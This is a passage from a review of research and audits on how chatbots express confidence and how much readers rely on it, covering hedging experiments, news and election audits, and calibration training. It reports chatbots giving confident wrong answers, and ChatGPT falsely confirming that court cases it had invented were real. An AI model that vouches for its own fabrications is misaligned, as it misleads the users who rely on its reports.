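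Hedging a right answer can do harm, however. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered the share of right final answers from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right, and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. If a is the share of hedged answers that are right, hedging helps overall when

8.4 · (1 − a) > 3.0 · a

This is true when a is below about 74%. The same calculation gives a limit of about 57% for general hedges, which lowered users' accuracy by 11.7 points when the model's answer was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the answer was wrong. These limits are rough, because they come from an exploratory analysis of a small number of questions. Still, they show why a model shouldn't hedge every answer. If 90% of its answers were right, adding first-person hedges to every answer would lower its users' accuracy by about 2 points.

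Poelitz and colleagues tested how much the placement of hedges matters. They showed 210 people in the UK recorded turns from a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI selects it. The person usually can't see which piece the AI chose. Participants judged whether the choice was right and said whether they would accept it.

One group saw the AI's original message, which often just repeated the instruction. Other groups also saw an exact description of the chosen piece, either alone or with hedges. For one hedged group, the researchers used the correct answers to hedge about half of the AI's mistakes and none of its correct choices. For the other, hedges appeared when the AI's own estimates were spread over many pieces. A final group saw the original message and the board.

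The AI was right on only 36% of these turns. The last two columns of the table are calculations of how often people would make the right decision, by accepting a right choice or not accepting a wrong one. The final column assumes the AI was right 80% of the time and people's acceptance rates stayed the same.

| What participants saw | Accepted right choices | Accepted wrong choices | Right decisions, AI 36% right | Right decisions, AI 80% right |
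|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43% | 68% |
| Added description | 79% | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| Description, hedges on known errors | 74% | 36% | 67% | 72% |
| Description, hedges from the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% | 58% |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 68% | 66% |

Hedges on known errors worked about as well as letting people see the board. But a real system can't place hedges this way, because its errors aren't known in advance. Compared with the description alone, hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty lowered acceptance of right choices more than of wrong ones. These differences weren't statistically significant. Their likely cause is that the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating right choices from wrong ones on these turns (AUROC 0.50). When the AI hedged a right choice, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%.

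The final column shows the results for a more accurate AI, one that is right 80% of the time. Poorly placed hedges would leave people worse off than the original message, and perfectly placed ones would hardly improve on a plain description. The calculation is only illustrative, since people would probably trust a more accurate AI more. But an exact description of what the AI has done seems a safer improvement than a hedge, because it lets people find errors that the AI hasn't noticed.

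### Explanations, sources and inconsistencies

Chatbots usually give reasons for an answer and often link to sources, which can affect readers as much as an explicit statement of confidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, then tested their observations in an experiment with 308 people. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had clickable sources.

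Explanations led people to rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. Both made people more confident in their final answers and less likely to ask follow-up questions, so a study that measured only confidence would have missed their opposite effects on reliance on wrong answers.

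Explanations can also contain clues that the answer is wrong. Of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, 3 contained contradictions, and people relied less on those answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or none. The researchers didn't plant these contradictions, so other features of the three explanations might have contributed. But the result suggests that if developers remove contradictions faster than errors, readers will lose one of the few signs of a wrong answer they can spot without outside help. Removing awkward prose may have the same effect because, as Kim and colleagues point out, readers who don't engage closely with an explanation may judge it by its fluency.

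### Highlighting doubtful passages

A single confidence rating for a long reply doesn't tell readers which part to check. One of Warren's interviewees suggested putting the doubtful parts in bold, and Villavicencio, Pan and Wang tested a similar idea in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026). They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with replies from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the replies. A second also saw an uncertainty score for the whole reply, and a third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each. A fourth saw each word of the reply shaded red according to how low a probability the model had assigned it.

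Shading doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often, 73% of the time versus 67% for the plain replies. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the AI was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. One possible reason is that shading a few words makes the rest look reliable. The shading can also fall on the wrong words because, as the laboratory measurements showed, token probability depends on how predictable the wording is. A harmless word with many synonyms may therefore look more doubtful than a wrong dose.

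People who saw the diagram agreed with the AI about as often as those who saw plain replies, but they clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56%, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. They seem to have examined the diagram instead of checking outside sources.

None of the displays made people's answers more accurate. The share of right answers ranged from 62% to 66%, with no significant differences. Each display had its own design and its own way of measuring confidence, so the experiment can't show that the level of detail caused the differences in behavior. The experiment tests the methods available to developers, which tend to assign too little uncertainty to wrong answers.

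Warren and colleagues cite two other experiments with highlighting, which had mixed results. Do and colleagues found that highlighting text according to its factuality made answers easier to check and increased trust. Bo, Wan and Anderson found that highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers.

### Learning from experience

Readers might learn to correct for a model's overconfidence. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust*. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of colored dots, followed by an AI's judgment of which color had the most dots and how confident it was. Participants decided whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue.

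People learned quickly over 50 rounds. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, the share of their judgments that were right rose from 55% to 87% with an overconfident AI, from 62% to 88% with an underconfident AI, and from 62% to 86% with one that was neither. When the researchers reversed the signal, so that low confidence meant the AI was probably right, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of people never learned the pattern well.

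Li and Steyvers describe the reader's interpretation with a simple formula. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the reader's estimate of the chance that it is right,

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the reader's general trust and w is how strongly the reader responds to changes in confidence. A reader with b = 0 and w = 1 accepts every stated figure as it is. On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they would have read a stated 10% as about 29%, 50% as 65% and 90% as 89%. After each round, both values shift in proportion to how far the outcome differed from the reader's estimate. Someone who uses an overconfident AI therefore lowers b until their reading of its figures matches its results.

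This is encouraging, but the task was much easier than learning to interpret a chatbot. The "overconfident" AI typically gave about 88% confidence when it was right and 50% when it was wrong. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99 when calculated from the formula that generated the scores. People only had to learn that the dividing line was near 75% instead of 50%. Language models' confidence is usually much less informative. If a chatbot states 90% for nearly everything, users can learn from experience to discount that figure, but not which answers to doubt.

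Feedback is also rarer in ordinary use. The participants saw about 25 mistakes in 50 rounds and learned of each one immediately. A user whose chatbot is wrong 5% of the time would need to ask about 500 questions to encounter 25 mistakes, and would have to notice each one without being told.

There is less evidence on instruction. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about the limits of language models reduced excessive trust. But a general warning doesn't teach people what a confidence figure means. Warren and colleagues propose explaining whether a percentage refers to the chance of being right or to agreement with a source, and what it is based on. They didn't test these explanations, which would address the confusion they found in interviews more directly than a new label design would.

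### Whether users will accept hedges

Expressing honest doubt may drive users away. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges lowered people's wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91, and one participant called its answers "very non-committal". In Warren's experiment, high-confidence answers made a slightly better impression than low-confidence ones, at least until people learned whether the answers were right.

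However, people don't always prefer the assistant that helps them most. In the experiment with clarifying questions, people were more satisfied with the assistant that asked questions, even though they accepted more of its errors. In the medical experiment, the group that saw hedged answers was the least eager to use the AI but made better decisions than the other two groups that saw its answers. Training a model on users' ratings alone could therefore make it more popular but its users less accurate.

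Preferences also depend on whether people know an answer is wrong. Warren's interviewees said they would forgive a wrong answer given with low confidence but would react strongly to one given with high confidence. One said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." They were reacting to an imagined case, but this suggests that a preference for confident answers may not last once users discover the errors.

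A more practical reply is to hedge only the doubtful details and keep the rest of the answer direct. The medical experiment hedged half of all answers regardless of whether they were right, which is a harsh test of whether users will tolerate hedging. In the puzzle game, hedging only known errors reduced acceptance of right choices by just 5 points compared with a description alone. But no existing model can place its hedges that well, and when Villavicencio and colleagues marked individual doubtful words, people agreed with wrong answers slightly more often. Selective hedging therefore depends on the training methods described earlier producing reliable confidence for each claim. Experiments also need to test whether readers of long answers notice the hedges and check the right details.

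General hedges didn't reduce people's wish to use the system, but their benefit was smaller than that of first-person hedges and statistically uncertain. This may be because people read them as being about the question rather than the AI. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 21% attributed the doubt to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw general ones.

### Single screenshots and planted errors

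Most of these experiments measure a first encounter with an unfamiliar system. Warren's participants saw a single screenshot, couldn't click on anything and had no decision to make. They had little reason to study a confidence label, so its effect could be larger when someone is about to take a medicine. It could also be smaller after someone has seen the same label many times. Li and Steyvers measured repeated use, but their experiment took only about nine minutes.

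The errors are also unusual. In both medical experiments, the AI was wrong half the time, so skepticism was right far more often than it would be with a good chatbot. Researchers also have to choose errors that participants have some chance of finding. Zheng and colleagues ran a pilot in which 21 people each saw one reply that broke a stated requirement and one that contradicted a source they could open. Six people found the broken requirement, but only one found the factual error, so the main experiment used only broken requirements. This made sense for detecting differences between groups, but it left out the kind of error people were least able to notice.

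To learn how people handle confidence out of habit, researchers would have to follow them for weeks as they ask their own questions, and record both what they do and what they say they do, because the two can differ widely. In the 2024 medical experiment, participants said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but according to the logs they clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some had apparently read only the titles of the links. One participant explained that if a title gave the same answer as the AI, "I assumed it was the right answer".

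## Audits and surveys of chatbots in public use

Audits from 2025 and 2026 found factual errors in the answers of chatbots in public use, with rates ranging from one answer in seven to more than one in three. The two audits that counted refusals found almost none. Readers could catch some of the factual errors by opening a source, but in a British survey only about a quarter of ChatGPT users said they would click a link to a media site.

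### The same questions every day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, covers ten weeks in which the charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. Staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, from simple factual queries to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. They judged accuracy, balance and consistency, as well as whether the answers expressed uncertainty and indicated that the chatbot's knowledge might be out of date.

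Many of the answers were accurate, and on some of the more sensitive civic questions, no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind the question. But chatbots sometimes presented an old policy or figure as current, and several presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

In council elections, for example, people voting in person need photo ID in England but not in Scotland or Wales. An answer that is right only for England is right for about 84% of the UK's population, so a model could give it 84% confidence and be calibrated. That figure wouldn't help a voter in Cardiff, who needs to know that the rule depends on where they live. Training a model to state more accurate percentages won't make it add this kind of caveat.

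The British consumer group Which? found similar errors about travel. Copilot wrongly stated that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed. ChatGPT described travel insurance as mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen countries, but only people travelling on a visa must have it, and UK residents don't need a visa. Which? also found that Copilot and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024, and that ChatGPT directed people with a lost pension to an advice service that no longer exists.

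Asking the same question every day catches errors that a single test would miss. If a chatbot gets it wrong on one day in ten, at random, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the problem, while 70 daily tests are almost certain to find it. Full Fact found a handful of clear cases of inconsistent answers, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

However, a chatbot's answer can change over ten weeks even if the model was sure of it each time, because the developer may update the model or its web searches may return different pages. A changed answer therefore isn't a measure of the model's internal confidence. Laboratory researchers avoid this problem by sampling one model repeatedly under the same conditions. Twenty-two questions are also too few to give a general error rate. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year, which should make it easier to see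 whether the chatbots improve.

### False claims circulating online

Models did worse in Full Fact's August 2026 test, the source of the Glasgow fire example. The charity asked them about fake content and false claims spreading online, including AI-generated images. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports dozens of major errors. Models made some of these errors after Full Fact had published an article on the claim, when a model with web search could in principle have found the correction.

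Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports a better result from the same month. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. AI summaries above search results did worse.

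The choice of claims may explain much of the difference. NewsGuard already had fact-checks of the foreign narratives, whereas there may be no reliable page about a new fake image. But a lack of reliable pages can't explain the errors models made after Full Fact had published its articles.

### Answers about the news

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers to 30 questions about the news. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

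The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common kind was sourcing (31%), for example a link to a page that doesn't support the claim. Significant problems with accuracy, which are closer to what other studies count as errors, affected 20%. Gemini had by far the worst overall result, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. All four chatbots had significant accuracy problems in between 18% and 22% of their answers.

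About 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Outdated information often caused errors. In one reply to the Dutch broadcaster NOS, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death.

The study has a section on overconfidence, but none of its five criteria measured it, so the evidence consists of examples and journalists' comments. A wrong answer would get the same mark for accuracy with or without a warning that it might be wrong. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they hadn't been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days,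 so an answer like this can lead readers to abandon a correct belief.

The chatbots refused 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), down from 3% in an earlier BBC study. The EBU suggests that chatbots had become more willing to answer, whether or not they could answer well. The drop is weak evidence for this, because Gemini accounted for 12 of the 13 refusals in the earlier study. A chatbot may also refuse a question it could answer. Copilot, for example, declined to discuss a Norwegian doctor accused of abusing patients, probably because of a safety filter. Still, a fifth of answers had significant accuracy problems, and the chatbots refused so few questions that they hardly ever declined when they should have.

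NewsGuard's figures show a much larger change. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the share of responses containing false claims about the news rose from 18% to 35% between August 2024 and August 2025, while the share of questions that chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero. So for every 100 questions, chatbots gave 17 more false answers and 14 more without false claims. Anyone who loses more from a false answer than they gain from a true one is worse off as a result.

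Among the questions chatbots did answer, the share of false responses also rose, from 26% to 35%. Either the questions they used to decline were harder, or something else had made their answers worse. Chatbots had begun searching the web in the same period, and an outside audit can't separate the effects of searching and answering more. Some of NewsGuard's prompts also assumed that the false claim was true or tried to get around the chatbots' safeguards, so the rates don't apply to ordinary questions. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots. It used only ten false claims, so a few easier claims could explain the fall.

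The BBC's own results suggest some progress. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in its first study to 37% in its part of the EBU study six months later. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance in samples of 362 and 237 answers. The comparison may understate the improvement because the first study used paid versions of three of the chatbots and the second used free ones. But the second study's questions were less likely to be about developing stories, which would exaggerate the improvement.

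The broadcasters also have a stake in the results, because they were grading how AI companies use their work and want more control over that use. Each broadcaster asked the chatbots to use its own sources where possible. Ordinary users seldom do this, and it may have produced some of the false attributions. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

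### Elections in 2026

The British thinktank Demos tested chatbots on elections and found factual errors in 34.1% of answers, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on "unreliable" AI services*. The errors included a wrong date for election day and an invented expenses scandal.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a larger American test of 12,542 answers from four chatbots on many subjects. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI also claims that 90% of the election answers were flawed, but it counts political bias and poor choice of sources as flaws, along with factual errors.

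A study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found a lower rate in October, when it asked seven chatbots practical questions about voting. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, states that 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate and that 5.9% contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date in one in three answers and ChatGPT in one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Claude had been among the best chatbots in NewsGuard's 2025 test, so a chatbot that does well on false news claims may still get registration deadlines wrong.

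Error counts don't measure whether chatbot users end up worse informed than people who look things up in other ways. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this on four political issues and found that people learned almost exactly as much from a chatbot as from searching the web. This is reassuring about chatbots in general, but an average gain in knowledge doesn't rule out harm to individuals, such as someone who misses a deadline because of a wrong answer.

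### Whether people check

Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in the UK for a study by AOP, an association of online publishers. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. AOP has an interest in these results because its members lose visitors when people don't click.

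The 26% figure measures checking only indirectly. It leaves out links to government sites and other sources, and people may click a link just to read more. It is also based on what people said they would do, and they may well do less, as they did in the medical experiment.

People trust an AI answer more when they trust the outlet it cites. Reeves (2026), in *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, reports that trust in an answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the outlet, about 25% when they were neutral, and about 10% when they completely distrusted it. Judging answers this way makes sense only if the links reliably support them. The EBU study's journalists found significant sourcing problems in almost a third of answers, and a reader who sees only the outlet's name can't tell which ones.

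Careful checking also takes time. Journalists in the EBU study reported that a single answer could take several hours to work through. Nobody can do that for every answer, so a reliable sign of doubt would help readers decide which ones to check. But in the survey by Warren and colleagues, asking for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking. Many people may see no need for one. In separate BBC research, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately.

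In an American poll described in the newsletter Anchor Change, 43% of voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, said they would use it to fact-check claims. Many of these answers were hypothetical, because only 9% of voters said they had ever used AI to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter. But a confident error is especially harmful to someone using a chatbot to fact-check, since they don't plan to check its answer elsewhere.

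### Invented cases in a New York court

In early 2023, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. ChatGPT couldn't yet search the web, and it supplied several court decisions that didn't exist. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief that cited them without checking whether they were real. According to Judge Kevin Castel's ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, Schwartz looked for one of the cases and couldn't find it, but it didn't occur to him that ChatGPT could have made it up. When he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, it answered that it was, and that the other cases were in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases and told the court. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

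Schwartz tried to check, but he did so by asking the same system that had made the error. The laboratory experiments showed that models tend to express more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. According to Open Data Institute research described in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, people follow wrong automated advice because they overlook signs of error or think the system's judgment is better than their own. Both reasons seem to apply here. It is unclear from the case whether a hedge from ChatGPT would have stopped him, and there is reason to doubt it, because his search had found nothing and that was a stronger warning than most hedges.

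## Evaluations that test model and reader together

A wrong answer does harm when a reader accepts it. How often readers accept wrong answers depends on how many errors the model makes, which of them it hedges, and how readers respond to hedges. An experiment that measures only one of these factors can give a misleading result, because the effect of improving one can depend on the other two.

### Counting accepted errors

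Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and hedges 8 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. If readers accept 90% of unhedged answers and 50% of hedged ones, they accept 16 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.5 = 16.4 wrong answers and 72 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.5 = 68.8 right ones.

The table shows the effect of changing the model, the readers or both. In the rows where the model makes half as many errors, it hedges the same share of its right answers, and the same share of its wrong answers, as in the matching rows without that change.

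| Change | Errors accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 | 68.8 |
| Half as many errors | 8.2 | 77.4 |
| Model hedges 12 of the 20 errors | 13.2 | 68.8 |
| Readers accept only 20% of hedged answers | 15.2 | 66.4 |
| Better hedging and stricter readers | 9.6 | 66.4 |
| All three changes | 4.8 | 74.7 |

Halving the errors helps more than any other single change. Whether stricter readers help depends on how well the model hedges. With the original hedging, they accept 1.2 fewer errors but also 2.4 fewer right answers, which is a net loss if the two matter equally. With the better hedging, they accept 3.6 fewer errors for the same loss of right answers. A researcher who used the original model to test a course on reading hedges might abandon the course, even though it would help people who use the model with better hedging.

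The example favors the better model by assuming that it hedges more errors without hedging more right answers. If it hedged 24 right answers instead of 8, the stricter readers would lose 7.2 right answers to avoid 3.6 errors. However, a reader who rejects a right answer may still find it elsewhere.

The example also assumes that readers don't become more trusting as the model improves. Even if these readers began accepting every answer, they would accept only 10 errors, so greater trust couldn't cancel the benefit of halving the errors. It could cancel the benefit for readers who were more skeptical at first, like the one in the first section who stopped checking once accuracy rose.

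Studies often measure only one side of this trade-off. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, lists 13 studies that measured overreliance but only 8 that measured underreliance. A study that counts only the errors that readers accept would favor a model that hedges everything.

### The gap between the model's confidence and the reader's

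In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, January 2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues measured a model's confidence and its readers' confidence in the same answers. The 301 participants, all native English speakers in the US, each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

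GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers measured the models' confidence using token probabilities on the multiple-choice questions and P(True) on the trivia, and did not show readers either measure. The columns for matched wording show results for explanations whose wording agreed with the model's confidence.

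| Model | ECE, model | ECE, readers, default wording | ECE, readers, matched wording | AUROC, model | AUROC, readers, default wording | AUROC, readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With the default explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although each model's internal confidence separated them fairly well. The gap in calibration was less consistent, since it was large on the multiple-choice questions, where readers were overconfident, but small on the trivia questions.

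Part of the readers' overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they included an unusually large share of questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger sample they came from. Readers who based their expectations on ordinary use would therefore have expected too many correct answers. The choice of questions can't explain why readers were so poor at telling which answers were wrong.

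The default explanations may also have sounded more confident than an ordinary reply. The prompt told the model which answer it had given and asked it to explain that answer, which encouraged it to argue for the answer rather than mention doubts.

### Longer explanations and matched wording

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations at three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") and three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest replies, with a median of 9 words, gave only the answer and the level of confidence.

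Readers' confidence followed the wording of the answer, but it also rose with the answer's length. The extra text didn't help them judge whether answers were correct. Their average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest replies. A developer who adds both a warranted hedge and a long explanation to an answer may therefore weaken the hedge's effect.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence closed between a third and two thirds of the gap in AUROC. For GPT-3.5, the rule assigned "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. Participants saw each level of wording about equally often, whatever the model's confidence. The researchers applied the rule afterwards and kept only the ratings where the wording happened to fit, which would be about a third of them. An announcement from UC Irvine (2025), the researchers'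 university, wrongly describes the wording participants saw as linked to the model's internal confidence.

This is a reasonable way to estimate how readers would respond to one well-worded answer. It is less reliable for predicting their response to a model that always matched its wording to its confidence, because these readers saw many uninformative hedges. They might have paid more attention if the hedges had been consistently informative.

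The researchers also chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same data, which overstates the method's benefit. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, readers had an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649. Both are still better than with default explanations, but the improvement is about half as large. In another experiment, 81 people read the default explanations rewritten at each level of confidence, and matching the wording to the model's confidence afterwards gave similar gains.

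Better judgments of the model didn't lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also chose their own answers, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording didn't change their accuracy. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but usually didn't know a better one. In the 2024 medical experiment, however, participants could search for information, and first-person hedges improved their final answers. Hedges seem to improve decisions only when readers have another way to find the answer.

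All three models are now old. Newer ones may hedge differently without being asked, so the size of these gaps in 2026 is unknown. The effect of length is more likely to have lasted, because it depends on readers as well as models.

### Wording and reliance in different languages

A model's hedges may also work differently in another language. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer 7,494 MMLU questions in each of five languages. They used examples in the prompt to get the models to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt, then calculated how often answers with strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure it is", were wrong.

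They measured reliance separately. For each of three languages, they recruited 45 people who also spoke English and showed them hard geography questions with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of how often a reader would accept a strongly worded answer that is wrong. These are the results for GPT-4o:

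| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Reliance on strong wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Estimated share that are wrong and accepted | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The French and Japanese results show why the error rate and the reliance rate both matter. Strongly worded answers were wrong slightly more often in French than in Japanese, but readers relied on them much less in French, so the estimated risk is lower in French. Both rates were higher in Japanese than in English, which together raise the estimated risk by more than half.

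GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but the extra hedging may not protect Japanese readers, because bilingual readers were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Earlier linguistic research had found that Japanese speakers routinely use weak phrases such as "I think", so readers may treat them as politeness. A developer who tuned a model's hedges on English readers would therefore misjudge their effect in Japanese.

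The estimates apply only to strongly worded answers, and models use strong wording more in some languages than in others. In German, 53% of GPT-4o's phrases were strong, so about 5.1% of all its answers would be strongly worded, wrong and accepted. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were weak, so at most 41% were strong and at most 4.8% of all its answers would be strongly worded, wrong and accepted. By this count, German is slightly worse than Japanese, but a full comparison would also have to include the hedged errors that readers accept.

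No participant read an answer from the MMLU test, so multiplying the rates assumes that people would rely on a strongly worded wrong answer as readily as on the opening of a reply to a geography question. They might rely on it less if the full answer looked implausible, or more if it came with a persuasive explanation.

### Training on what a listener accepts

A developer can train a model directly to help readers accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) did this in *LACIE*, using a second language model as the listener. They sampled ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions, removed the answer from each reply, and told the listener to judge only by how confident the rest sounded.

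The method uses the listener's decisions to rank replies for direct preference optimization. Right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects tie for first, followed by right answers that it rejects, then wrong answers that it accepts. Training therefore affects every cue the listener responds to, including tone and detail as well as hedges.

Training with the simulated listener raised average AUROC by 21 points across three pretrained models. For the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.74. Training the same model only to prefer right answers raised it to 0.58, so most of the gain came from including the listener.

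The test with people was much smaller. Five people judged answers that the Mistral model gave before and after training. The researchers excluded questions whose answers the judges already knew, which left 79 replies from the original model and 78 from the trained one.

| Human judgments | Original model | After LACIE training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

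Readers accepted 41% of wrong answers, down from 76%, and almost as many right answers as before. If the same rates applied to 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, readers would accept about 8 wrong answers instead of 15, and about 65 right answers instead of 67. That would be a better result than either better hedging or stricter readers produced in the earlier example.

Ordinary readers would probably respond less well to confidence cues than these judges did. The judges first had to pass a test by accepting clearly confident answers and rejecting clearly unsure ones, which screened out people who ignore such cues. They were also told that accepting a wrong answer would be penalized twice as heavily as rejecting a right one, and that they should reject any answer less than 50% likely to be right. Many chatbot users have no such rule in mind.

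Some of the improvement may also have come from the model declining to answer. On the automatic test, the trained Mistral model declined about a quarter of the questions, although its training included no examples of declining. Its accuracy over all questions fell from 55% to 45%, while its accuracy on the questions it attempted stayed at about 60%. It would have gotten most of the declined questions wrong, but the original model had answered a third of them correctly.

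Training on acceptance can also make a model more forceful when it is confident. In one example, the trained model answered that the attack on Pearl Harbor took place in December, stated 100% confidence and added "Duh". Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that users might find this annoying. An authoritative tone also makes the model more convincing when it is confident but wrong.

### Training on what a reader predicts

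Whether a reader accepts or rejects an answer is a crude measure of the reader's belief. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) instead define a paragraph as calibrated if it lets its reader make calibrated predictions. This definition works for text with many claims, because a researcher can ask the reader any question that the paragraph bears on.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in two steps. In the first, the model wrote several paragraphs on the same topic, and another language model summarized them, stating confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. If nine out of ten paragraphs named one band and the other named a different one, the summary would state about 90% confidence in the first band. The Llama model then learned to write such summaries.

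The second step was reinforcement learning. A simulated reader used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. If p is the probability it gave to the right answer, then

reward = ln p

The reward is −0.11 when the reader assigns the right answer a probability of 90%, −0.69 at 50% and −3.0 at 5%. An unsure model does best by leading the reader to spread probability over the plausible answers according to how likely each one is. Giving a deliberately wrong answer with no confidence, which some of the rewards described earlier encourage, gains nothing here because it leaves the reader without the right answer.

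The table compares this training with training for factual answers alone, on new trivia questions. Accuracy is how often the reader judged the correct answer to be the most likely one.

| Training | Accuracy, human readers | ECE, human readers | Accuracy, simulated reader | ECE, simulated reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers only | 59.6% | 0.404 | 63.3% | 0.367 |
| Summaries with confidence | 57.4% | 0.163 | 61.0% | 0.166 |
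| Summaries, then reward for predictions | 60.1% | 0.116 | 64.7% | 0.108 |

People's predictions became much better calibrated, with no loss of accuracy. Learning to write the summaries produced 84% of that improvement, before training added any reward for readers' predictions.

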